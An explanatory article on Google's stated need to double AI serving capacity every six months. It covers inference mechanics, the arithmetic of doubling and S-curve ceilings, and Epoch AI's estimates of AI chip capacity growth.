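# Can AI serving capacity keep doubling every six to twelve months?

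## What did Google say it needed, and what is serving capacity?

Serving capacity is how much work a fleet of computers can do at one time when running trained AI models for users, at a speed those users will accept. Engineers call this work serving or inference, which is separate from training, the earlier work of building the model from data. Every question to a chatbot uses serving capacity, and so does every step of an AI agent, a program that carries out a longer task for someone. A fleet's capacity depends on its chips, the memory and networks that feed them, the software that distributes the work, and the model, since a large model needs more work for each answer than a small one.

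In November 2025 Google's head of AI infrastructure told staff that the company needed to double its serving capacity every six months for the next four to five years. At that pace, capacity quadruples each year. Google and the other hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, are all building quickly. Whether any of them can keep up such growth depends on chips, memory, electricity, money and demand, and heavily on exactly what has to double.

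### The presentation of 6 November 2025

Amin Vahdat, then Google's vice president for machine learning, systems and cloud AI, spoke at an all-hands meeting on 6 November. The business news channel CNBC obtained his presentation and reported it on 21 November. PC Gamer's *Google needs to double its AI serving capacity 'every six months'* reproduces two claims from a slide titled "AI compute demand": "Now we must double every six months" and "the next 1000x in 4-5 years".

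The two claims are consistent only at the slow end of that range. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2^10 = 1,024, and at six months each they take five years. The same increase in four years would require doubling every 4.8 months (48 ÷ 10).

Vahdat said Google had to deliver the thousandfold increase "for essentially the same cost and increasingly, the same power, the same energy level", a condition that is harder to meet than the growth itself. Gizmodo's *Google Exec Claims Company Needs to Double Its AI Serving Capacity* prints the remark with "than its competitors" in brackets, which would make it a comparison with rivals. PC Gamer quotes it without those words, and the slide's "next 1000x" also suggests growth from Google's own present level. Vahdat admitted that this would not be easy. He hoped to achieve it through co-design, which means developing chips, software and models together.

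Read literally, the condition means that each unit of service must eventually take about a thousandth of the money and energy it took in 2025. Google has not held its spending flat. At the start of 2026, its parent company, Alphabet, planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers) of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, according to Latitude Media's *Catalyst live from Transition-AI 2026* (2026). By July, Alphabet had raised the plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Cloud CEO Says Customers Are Spending 50% Above Commitments*. The condition therefore looks more like a goal for engineers than a limit on spending.

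Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, warned staff of an "intense" 2026. He acknowledged the worry about an AI bubble but considered underinvesting the greater risk, according to TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months*. He argued that Google's finances made it better able than its competitors to absorb a downturn, and that it could miss opportunities later if it held back. His example, reported in The National CIO Review's *Google Pushes to Double Capacity as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, was the video generator Veo, which Google could not offer to as many people as it wanted because it lacked computing capacity. This is decent evidence of a shortage in 2025, but it doesn't support the slide's assumption that demand will grow a thousandfold by 2030.

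The slide is best understood as an internal target based on the demand Google expected, not as a measurement of past growth or a published forecast. The quoted lines give no starting level or unit, so an outsider could not tell in 2030 whether Google had met the target. In *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, thought Google could probably achieve the pace. Boloor gave no calculation, and he named power, cooling, network bandwidth and construction time as the real bottlenecks.

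### Why CNBC changed "compute" to "serving"

CNBC originally reported that Google had to double its compute capacity, then changed "compute" to "serving", according to Gizmodo. Compute is calculating power, measured in arithmetic operations per second. A Google spokesperson complained to Gizmodo that the original headline gave the impression that Google was doubling its number of chips or its megawatts of electricity, and said Vahdat "was not talking about a capital buildout of anything approaching the magnitude suggested". More capable chips and more efficient models would supply part of the increase, and the company also mentioned software and new investment in its statement.

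Serving capacity is an output, and a company can double it with far fewer than twice as many chips. If Google instead doubled its chips every six months for five years, it would have about a thousand times as many as it has now. If each chip drew as much power as today's, a fleet that now draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) would draw about a thousand.

Google had an interest in the milder reading, because fear of an AI bubble had pulled down share prices that same week. But Vahdat had set his condition about cost and power at the meeting, two weeks before any headline, and that condition makes no sense for a plan to buy a thousand times as many chips. CNBC's first wording also had some basis, because the slide's title mentioned compute and Vahdat listed compute among the things Google had to deliver.

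News accounts distinguish compute from serving capacity in different ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes compute as the physical infrastructure for training, while Gizmodo uses the term for all of a company's AI infrastructure. Google's complaint was about the gap between what goes into a data centre (chips and electricity) and what comes out (answers), and it did not depend on either definition.

### How a data centre answers one request

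When someone types a question into a chatbot, software cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model processes, each roughly a short word or part of one. A scheduling program then sends the request to a group of chips that already hold the model. The largest models need many chips working together, as Vahdat told Latitude Media, so the network between the chips matters too.

The chips first process the prompt. All its tokens are known at the start, so the chips can work on them in parallel. They store intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache, or KV cache, so they don't have to process the whole conversation again at every later step.

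After that, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and the stored context from memory, and calculate which token should come next. They then add that token to the text and repeat the process, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

Invented but simple figures show the scale. Take a model whose weights fill 100 gigabytes, on a chip that can read 5,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. One pass through the weights takes 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 seconds, so one user receives 50 tokens a second and waits ten seconds for the 500-token answer. The chip need not make that pass for a single user, however. If it works on 40 requests together, one pass yields 40 tokens, one for each, and the chip produces 40 × 50 = 2,000 tokens a second. (The sum leaves out the time for calculation and for fetching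 the 40 stored contexts, both of which lower the real figure.)

Memory therefore has to deliver the weights quickly and hold the context of every request in progress. Google designed its TPU 8i, one of its tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's own AI chips), with both needs in mind. The chip has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory beside the processor), 50% more than its predecessor. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, says in Network World's *Google transforms its data center architecture for agent era* that keeping more of the KV cache on the chip makes replies faster and cheaper.

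The definition includes "at an acceptable speed" because an operator can serve more requests at once if each response is slower. A person in a chat notices delays, but an agent working overnight can wait longer for each token, so the operator can group more of its requests together.

### Four routes to twice the capacity

In this simplified picture the output of a fleet is a product:

tokens per second = chips × requests per chip × (memory speed ÷ size of the weights)

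A fleet of 1,000 such chips produces 1,000 × 40 × (5,000 ÷ 100) = 2 million tokens a second. Doubling any one of the first three numbers doubles the output, as does halving the size of the weights.

| Route | Chips | Requests per chip | Memory speed (GB/s) | Weights (GB) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fleet | 1,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 100 | 2 million |
| More chips | 2,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 100 | 4 million |
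| Better chips | 1,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 100 | 4 million |
| Better software | 1,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 100 | 4 million |
| Smaller model | 1,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 50 | 4 million |

Only the first route needs more machines. The smaller model counts as a gain only if its answers are about as good as before.

In practice, a company uses all four at once and adds new chips alongside the old ones. If the operator adds 200 chips of double speed to the original 1,000, output rises to 1,000 × 2,000 + 200 × 4,000 = 2.8 million tokens a second. If better software and a smaller model then each raise output by 20%, the total is 2.8 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.03 million, about double the original capacity with 20% more chips.

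Vahdat's condition makes doubling harder. Suppose old and new chips draw equal power and total power can't rise, so the operator has to remove 200 old chips to make room for the new ones. The chips then produce 800 × 2,000 + 200 × 4,000 = 2.4 million tokens a second, and the same two gains of 20% raise this to 3.46 million, or 1.73 times the starting capacity. To double capacity, software and model improvements would together have to raise output by 67% instead of 44%. The slide calls for a doubling under this condition every six months, ten times in a row.

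Lohmeyer told Network World that Google's latest systems do the same work for almost half the cost, so customers can serve twice as many users for the same money, and that a new generation arrives about once a year. Google sells these systems, so this is not an independent assessment. Even if the claim is accurate, the capacity bought with each dollar spent on new machines would double once a year, while the slide calls for capacity across the whole fleet to double twice a year.

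*Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Google has gone from releasing one TPU every two years to two in a single year, and that Vahdat expects the pace to increase. But counting releases can overstate the growth in serving capacity. The eighth TPU generation consists of one chip for training and another for inference, a split that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had called sensible in the Los Angeles Times' *Google challenges Nvidia with new chips to speed up AI* (2026). If those are the two chips Peddie counts, serving gained one new chip that year.

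Google can also get more serving capacity from machines it already has. Vahdat described two ways to do this to Latitude Media in April 2026. Teams that train models want the newest chips after a year or two, and Google can then use their old site for serving. Google can also promise less reliability. Vahdat said many of his internal customers would choose 99% availability with twice the capacity over 99.99% availability, even though 99% availability means 3.65 days without service a year. He indicated that Google already makes such trades. Both methods can increase capacity suddenly, but neither can be repeated indefinitely. For example, a company that already uses half its chips for serving can double that share only once, which would leave no chips for training.

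Longer answers reduce the number of answers a fleet can serve. At 500 tokens an answer, the starting fleet gives 4,000 answers a second. If a newer model writes 2,000 tokens for each answer because it reasons at length first, the same fleet gives 1,000. Token capacity would then have to double twice just to return to 4,000 answers a second. Converge Digest's *Cisco AI Summit* reports a similar view from Vahdat, that efficiency keeps improving but expanding AI capabilities rapidly absorb the gains. A claim that capacity has doubled is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit and the model.

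### Planning for 2028 and 2029

Software can change within weeks, but buildings, power connections and chips take years. *Google names new chief of AI infrastructure buildout* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Google had made Vahdat chief technologist for AI infrastructure in December 2025. He discussed these lead times again on 1 December 2026 at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York. According to Boursorama's *La vente de puces d'IA n'a pas freiné Google dans la course*, a French version of the Reuters report, he said that Google had made its budget decisions for 2026 a few years earlier and was now making those for 2028 and 2029. Those earlier decisions cannot have settled everything, since Alphabet raised its spending plan during 2026 and Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in July that the company would rent outside capacity for a few quarters to meet demand.

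Vahdat said that Google would do much better if it had to predict its needs only 12 or 18 months ahead, instead of 24, 36 or 48. Shorter forecasts leave a narrower range to plan for. If demand doubles every six to twelve months, it will be between two and four times today's level in one year, and between 16 and 256 times in four years. Vahdat named the time it takes to obtain power as a main target for shortening.

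While capacity is short, Google also has to choose who gets it. In October 2026, Pichai said that Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, gets priority for computing capacity for its frontier research, even where this limits near-term sales at Google Cloud (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). New machines may therefore go to research before they serve customers.

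The slide's thousandfold increase is due between November 2029 and November 2030, counting from the November 2025 meeting. The decisions Vahdat described in December 2026 already extend to the start of that period. Lohmeyer says chip design has to start at least two years before release, so the choices Google makes by 2028 will determine much of the hardware it has by the target date. Google has more time to work on software and models.

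## What does a doubling every six, nine or twelve months add up to?

Steady doubling multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If capacity doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by

growth factor = 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings. If capacity doubles every nine months, three years contain 36 ÷ 9 = 4 doublings, and 2^4 = 16, so the fleet can do sixteen times as much work as at the start. The doubling time in months is d = 12 × log 2 ÷ log(yearly growth factor). A quantity that grows 3.3x a year doubles every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.519 ≈ 7 months.

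*Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, a 1978 paper by the physicist Albert Bartlett, uses a well-known shortcut for finding the doubling time in years, which is to divide 70 by the percentage growth per year. This works for slow growth, such as oil consumption rising 7% a year (70 ÷ 7 = 10 years), but fails for year-on-year growth as fast as AI's. Doubling every year means growth of 100% a year, for which the shortcut gives 0.7 years, or 8.4 months instead of 12.

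The table applies the full formula to four doubling times. All the multi-year figures are extrapolations, which assume that the pace never changes.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In four years | In five years | Time to 1000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4x | 256x | 1,024x | 5.0 years |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 116x | 380x | 5.8 years |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 40x | 102x | 7.5 years |
| 12 months | 2x | 16x | 32x | 10.0 years |

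The six-month row uses the pace on Google's slide. The seven-month row is based on an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The nine-month row is based on Epoch AI's finding that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Both estimates measure the computing power of chips, which is only one part of serving capacity.

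Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in capacity. Over five years, capacity grows 1,024x if it doubles every six months, but only 380x if it doubles every seven. Measurement error compounds in the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. Over five years, that narrow interval widens to between 80x (2.4^5) and 143x (2.7^5).

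### Four years or five

Capacity that doubles every six months reaches 256x after four years, about a quarter of the slide's target. The two doublings in the fifth year supply three-quarters of the total increase, so a company exactly on schedule would still look far behind after four years.

To reach the target in four years, capacity would have to double every 4.8 months, which is growth of 2^(12/4.8) = 5.7x a year instead of 4x. If Google kept up that pace for a fifth year, capacity would reach 2^(60/4.8), or about 5,800 times its starting level. The slide's "4-5 years" therefore covers two growth paths that would differ by a factor of almost six by late 2030.

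A late doubling also means the rest must come faster. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the other nine have to fit into the remaining 48 months of the five-year schedule, at about 5.3 months each.

### Stock and additions

Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time is for the stock (all the capacity installed so far), while its nine-month doubling time is for additions (the capacity installed in one period). Statisticians calculate a stock from additions by summing past investment and correcting for retirement and lost efficiency, as the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009) sets out.

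If no capacity is retired, half of it is always younger than one doubling time, whether that is six, nine or twelve months. A stock that is now S was S/2 one doubling time ago, so the other S/2 has arrived since. Bartlett illustrated this with the legend of the chessboard, where each square holds twice as many grains of wheat as the one before. The sixth square holds 32 grains, one more than the 31 on the first five squares together.

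If the stock grows by a factor g each year and is now S, it was S/g a year ago, so the share less than a year old is 1 − 1/g. That share is 75% when capacity doubles every six months and 50% when it doubles every twelve.

Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia fit this formula well. Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100, made up 3% of Nvidia's installed computing power in the first quarter of 2023 and 77% in the last quarter of 2024. The total roughly quadrupled in between, so the formula predicts that 1 − 1/4 = 75% of it would be new. The actual share was slightly higher because a few Hopper chips were already in place at the start and some older chips were no longer counted by the end.

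Additions have to grow as fast as the stock. In any year they equal (g − 1) times the stock at the start of that year, and this opening stock is itself g times larger each year. A company that doubles its hardware every six months must install, every year, three times everything it had when the year began. From a stock of 100, that means adding 300, then 1,200, then 4,800. (Better software raises the output of old and new chips alike, so if it supplies part of the growth in serving capacity, the hardware can grow more slowly and will be older on average.)

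Retirement adds to the bill. Economists estimate a country's capital stock with a formula that appears in *Aggregate Capital Stock Estimations* (2017):

stock = investment ÷ (growth rate + depreciation rate)

The additions required each year equal the opening stock × (growth rate + depreciation rate). Suppose a tenth of the fleet wears out each year. If the stock doubles every twelve months, additions must equal 100% + 10% = 110% of the opening stock, and replacements are a small share of them. If growth slowed to 10% a year, additions would equal 20% of the opening stock, and half of them would be replacements.

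Suppose that additions stop keeping pace. In this invented example, the stock quadrupled from 25 to 100 units over the last year, so additions that year were 75 units. From then on, additions either double each year or stay flat, and no units are retired.

| Year | Additions, doubling | Stock | Stock growth | Additions, flat | Stock | Stock growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100 | 4x | 75 | 100 | 4x |
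| 1 | 150 | 250 | 2.5x | 75 | 175 | 1.75x |
| 2 | 300 | 550 | 2.2x | 75 | 250 | 1.43x |
| 3 | 600 | 1,150 | 2.09x | 75 | 325 | 1.3x |
| 4 | 1,200 | 2,350 | 2.04x | 75 | 400 | 1.23x |
| 5 | 2,400 | 4,750 | 2.02x | 75 | 475 | 1.19x |

The stock of capacity grows each year by a factor of 1 + additions ÷ opening stock. When additions grow more slowly than the stock, this factor falls towards the growth factor of additions. If additions double each year, capacity reaches 47.5 times its starting level after five years, compared with 1,024 times if additions keep quadrupling. Even flat additions multiply the stock nearly fivefold over the same period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also points out that flat capital expenditure can still enlarge the stock of computing power for years.

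The same article estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7x those of 2024. So each unit of stock at the start of 2025 had become three by the end, two of them new. Suppose additions then grow 2.5x a year, to 5 units in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027. The stock rises from 3 units to 8 and then to 20.5, growing 2.7x and then 2.6x. In this extrapolation, the stock's doubling time lengthens from about seven and a half months towards nine, even though additions keep growing at a constant 2.5x a year.

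### Growth as a product

Money and electricity enter through two identities, equations that are true by definition:

capacity growth = spending growth × growth in performance per dollar

capacity growth = power growth × growth in performance per watt

If a company spends three times as much and each dollar buys twice the capacity, it gets 3 × 2 = 6 times the capacity. The second identity works the same way, with watts in place of dollars. Both identities describe the same growth, so multiplying all four factors would count that growth twice.

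Pilz and colleagues similarly split the 2.5x yearly growth of leading AI supercomputers into 1.6x more chips and 1.6x more performance per chip (1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56; the difference from 2.5 is due to rounding).

Combining doubling times is less obvious than combining growth factors, because it requires adding the doublings per month. If performance per dollar doubles every 24 months and spending doubles every 12, capacity grows by 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8 of a doubling each month, so it doubles every eight months. For capacity to double every six months with the same improvement in performance per dollar, spending must grow by 1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8 of a doubling each month. Spending would then double every eight months and be 2^(60/8) ≈ 181 times as high after five years.

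The first identity applies to the capacity added each year, which depends on that year's spending and performance per dollar. The second applies to the whole stock, because old chips use electricity too. It therefore has to use the fleet's average performance per watt, which lags behind that of the newest chips. Confusing additions with the stock gives wrong answers when growth speeds up or slows down. Under steady growth the distinction hardly matters, because both grow at the same rate and the fleet average improves as fast as the newest chips do.

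Performance must be measured in the same terms as capacity. If capacity means peak computing power, only better or cheaper chips can raise performance per dollar. If it means tokens served, software improvements and smaller models can raise it too. Vahdat's condition about cost and power requires both to stay constant, so performance per dollar and performance per watt, measured in service delivered, would each have to quadruple every year.

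### What a ceiling does

Even a tenfold increase in any limit on capacity allows only log2(10) ≈ 3.3 more doublings. Those take about 20 months if capacity doubles every six months, 30 months if it doubles every nine and 40 months if it doubles every twelve.

Bartlett illustrates doubling with bacteria that double in number every minute and fill their bottle at noon. At 11:55 the bottle is only 1/32 full, so the problem would be easy to miss. If the bacteria get three more empty bottles at 11:59, quadrupling their space, all four are full by 12:02.

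This arithmetic also makes the date when growth reaches a limit easier to estimate than the limit. A forecaster who gets the limit wrong by a factor of two gets the date wrong by just one doubling time. An error in the pace shifts the date more. With room for a thousandfold increase, growth reaches the limit in five years if capacity doubles every six months, and in ten years if it doubles every twelve.

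A ceiling on capacity can rise over time. If a company can obtain at most ten times its present electricity, but its performance per watt doubles every 24 months, then by the second identity its capacity ceiling also doubles every 24 months. Capacity that doubles every six months gains on that ceiling by 1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8 of a doubling a month. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the company reaches the ceiling in 3.32 × 8 = 27 months, only about seven months later than it would if performance per watt stayed fixed.

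The effect of a limit depends on whether it caps total capacity or the amount added each year. Bartlett's bottle caps the total, as a fixed supply of electricity would. When the limit is on additions, as with a chip factory running at full output, a company's capacity keeps growing by the same amount each year, as in the flat-additions columns above, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

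### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Real growth rarely runs at full speed into a wall. It usually slows on the way, and the standard picture of this is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as

growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the present level, L the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and the equation is that of an exponential. At half the ceiling the bracket has fallen to 0.5. This is the turning point, after which each year adds less than the one before.

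The next table compares three curves that start at 1 and have the same growth rate k, equivalent to a doubling every six months. One has no ceiling, and the other two are logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 100. The logistic values come from L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) ÷ 2^n), where L is the ceiling and n is the number of six-month periods.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
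| 1 | 4 | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 60.2 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 256 | 204 | 72.1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 506 | 91.2 |

After a year the curves are within 3% of each other, and no outside estimate of AI capacity is anywhere near accurate enough to tell them apart. After five years the highest is eleven times the lowest. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate, k, but almost none about the ceiling, L.

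If a curve is known to be logistic, three exact values are enough to calculate its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues show that this is not true of all S-shaped curves, using a family of curves that grow purely exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow only after that. Even infinitely many exact measurements from below the halfway point could not distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000.

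Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well a fit recovers a ceiling from noisy data. They drew five noisy points leading up to the turning point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Those averages overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers began by assuming that the ceiling lay anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer. They also warn that a single trial is far less certain than the average.

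Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. They often place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues would generally treat an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. Their examples include decades of failed predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

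There is a similar dispute about AI. The research organisation METR reads its measurements of AI capabilities since 2019 as exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds that the turning point, where growth starts to slow, has already passed. The paper presents this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, which is fair. But it is weak evidence of an actual slowdown, because such fits tend to put the turning point near the present whether or not growth is slowing.

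Additions show a slowdown somewhat earlier than the stock does. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the stock still grows 2.5x in year five, but additions grow only 2.1x, and in year six they stop growing. Quarterly additions are noisy, though. Epoch AI sees some evidence that their growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that Broadcom, a chip company, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, partly because of a shift to more powerful chips. At that rate, shipments would grow 16x in a year, which is unrealistic.

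Sandberg and colleagues recommend estimating the limit from evidence other than the curve. An epidemiologist, for example, knows that a disease cannot infect more people than there are in the population. Serving capacity has no cap that clear, but factory output, power connections and budgets can all be measured directly.

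## How fast has AI capacity grown so far?

Quarterly sales of AI computing power have doubled about every nine months since 2024, and serving capacity has probably grown faster. Epoch AI modeled how well each chip runs AI agents and estimates that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could serve 4.6 times as much agent work as those sold by mid-2025. At that rate, capacity doubles every five and a half months, slightly faster than Google's slide requires. Both figures rely on estimates of chip sales, but the 4.6x is less certain because it also depends on Epoch's model.

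### Counting chips from company accounts

Chipmakers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers the numbers from their revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 of its B200 chips in the first quarter of 2025, with a range of 444,000 to 609,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of $37,000 a chip, which puts the total at $19.3 billion.

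Epoch AI then converts each chip into H100-equivalents, which are multiples of the peak computing power of Nvidia's H100. One B200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so that quarter's B200 sales added 521,000 × 2.53 = 1.32 million H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The data are much thinner for some companies than for others. The Nvidia and Google figures start in 2022, and those for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start in 2024. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take its Huawei intervals too literally. Its table shows Huawei selling exactly 100,000 Ascend 910B chips in every quarter of 2024, which looks like an annual estimate divided by four.

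Epoch AI also counts chips when a company sells them, which may be some time before they have a building and a power connection. A constant delay would shift the growth curve later without changing its slope, but if the delay lengthens, working capacity grows more slowly than sales.

### Why Epoch AI has two growth rates

Epoch AI's figure of 3.3x a year is the growth rate of the computing capacity added each quarter, although Epoch AI describes it as growth in the "total available computing capacity". According to its method notes, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter since 2022 and took the growth rate from the slope. The 90% interval is 2.7x to 4.1x a year, or a doubling time of six to eight months.

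*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gives the later figure of 2.5x, which also measures growth in additions, but only since 2024. The longer period includes 2023, when additions grew roughly 6x. Epoch AI links that surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100. For example, one year of 6x growth and two of 2.5x would multiply additions by 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5, an average of about 3.3x a year. A single trend line through those three years would show that average, even though additions didn't grow at that rate in any of them.

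The sales of Nvidia and Google alone, the two companies with the longest records, show the same slowdown. The later rows compare third quarters because the fourth quarter of 2025 is incomplete in Epoch AI's table.

| Period | H100-equivalents sold in first quarter of comparison | In last quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 91,000 | 534,000 | 5.9x |
| Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | 394,000 | 1.02 million | 2.6x |
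| Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 1.02 million | 3.17 million | 3.1x |

Growth picked up again in the last row, when Nvidia was replacing its Hopper chips with the newer Blackwell generation, so comparing two quarters a year apart can give a misleading rate. But growth in both later rows is far below that in the first. The interval of 2.7x to 4.1x reflects only the scatter of quarters around the fitted line, not the possibility that a straight line is the wrong shape. Since growth has slowed, 2.5x is the better guide to the current growth rate.

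The 3.3x figure may also be slightly too high because AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the data partway through. Their addition makes total sales appear to jump from 534,000 to 925,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024, when sales by Nvidia and Google rose only to 693,000. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because it estimates that the three companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for 232,000 of the H100-equivalents sold that quarter, or 25%. The 2.5x figure avoids this problem because it starts in 2024.

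Adding up all the sales in the same table gives a stock of 5.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2024 and 16.5 million a year later, a 3.3x increase. The headline figure therefore happened to be right for the stock that year, though Epoch AI had not fitted it to the stock. Growth has since slowed to 3x over calendar 2025 and 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, as expected when additions grow only 2.5x a year.

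### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents don't account for memory or networking. Nvidia's B200 and its successor, the B300, both count as 2.53 H100s in Epoch AI's table, though they can perform very differently in use.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measures how fast different systems run Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a B200 produces 4,015 tokens a second when each user receives 72 tokens a second. A GB300, a B300 in a rack of 72 linked chips, produces 19,064 at the same speed per user, or 4.7 times as many. Some of that gain comes from the rack's network, and H100-equivalents don't count that part.

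The exact ratio is uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports only 8,047 tokens a second for the GB300 on a coding-agent benchmark, at a slower 50 tokens a second per user. Slower responses normally let a chip produce more tokens in total, so the two tests probably differ in software, configuration or workload. SemiAnalysis reruns its tests continuously, and the ranking can change with each software release.

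Another problem is that Nvidia's financial reports combine the H100 and the H200. The H200 has the same peak computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory, so the mix of the two doesn't change a total in H100-equivalents but greatly affects estimates of memory. When Epoch AI estimated the total memory bandwidth of the chips sold, it had to model the switch from the H100 to the H200 with an S-curve anchored to six public data points.

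H100-equivalents are still useful for adding up chips from different makers, and they suit work that mostly needs raw calculation. But they are a poor measure of how many agents a fleet can serve.

### A measure built for serving

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as computing power (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's chip-sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method and results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year", 2026).

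A chip's score reflects how many agent requests it can serve at once. In the modelled workload, each request has a context of 262,000 tokens, about as much text as a long novel, which the system has already processed and cached. The chip then processes roughly 1,000 new tokens, so about 99.6% of the text in each request (262 ÷ 263) comes from the cache. This resembles an agent that has read many files and is taking one more step in its task.

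The index covers peak computing power, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips, and support for low-precision arithmetic, which saves space and time by using shorter numbers.

Doubling a chip's memory can more than double the number of requests it can handle at once, because the model's weights take up the same space however much memory the chip has. Suppose a hypothetical model has weights that fill 100 gigabytes and needs 12.5 gigabytes of cache for each request. A chip with 150 gigabytes of memory has 50 left after loading the weights, enough for 50 ÷ 12.5 = 4 requests. A chip with 300 gigabytes has 200 left, enough for 16 requests, or four times as many.

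SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, which replays recorded sessions of real coding agents, supports the emphasis on cached text, because most of each request there also comes from the cache. But the context in those sessions starts much shorter and grows with every turn, so Epoch AI's fixed 262,000 tokens is a demanding case that favours chips with plenty of memory. Operators can also move part of the cache to cheaper memory or to disk, as SemiAnalysis describes, which would help older chips. If typical agent work needs less than 262,000 tokens of context, the index overstates the gain from new hardware.

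### The result: 4.6x in a year

Epoch AI compared all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their capacity for agent work grew 4.6x, with a 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.1x. Their peak computing power in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, grew 2.6x. These are both figures for the stock, and the formula for doubling time gives:

agent serving capacity: 12 × log 2 ÷ log 4.6 = 5.5 months (5.1 to 5.8)

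8-bit computing power: 12 × log 2 ÷ log 2.6 = 8.7 months

The capacity obtained from each unit of computing power therefore rose by a factor of 4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of that increase. By mid-2026 they supplied 73% of the modelled serving capacity (47% from the B300 and GB300, 26% from the B200 and GB200) but only 50% of the peak computing power. The rest of the fleet supplied 27% of the capacity with the other half of the computing power, so Blackwell chips could serve 73 ÷ 27 = 2.7 times as much agent work per unit of peak computing power. Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14% of the total.

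The 4.6x describes what the hardware could do if every chip sold were available for this workload, but many of those chips train models instead. The index covers more and better chips but leaves out the other two routes to greater capacity, which are more mature software and more efficient models. If software improved over the year, real serving capacity grew faster than the hardware alone would suggest.

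When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the modelled throughput. This shortfall affects the estimated level of capacity more than its estimated growth. If every chip falls short by half, the estimated growth between the two years is still 4.6x. That estimate is too high only if the newest chips fall further short of their modelled throughput than the older ones.

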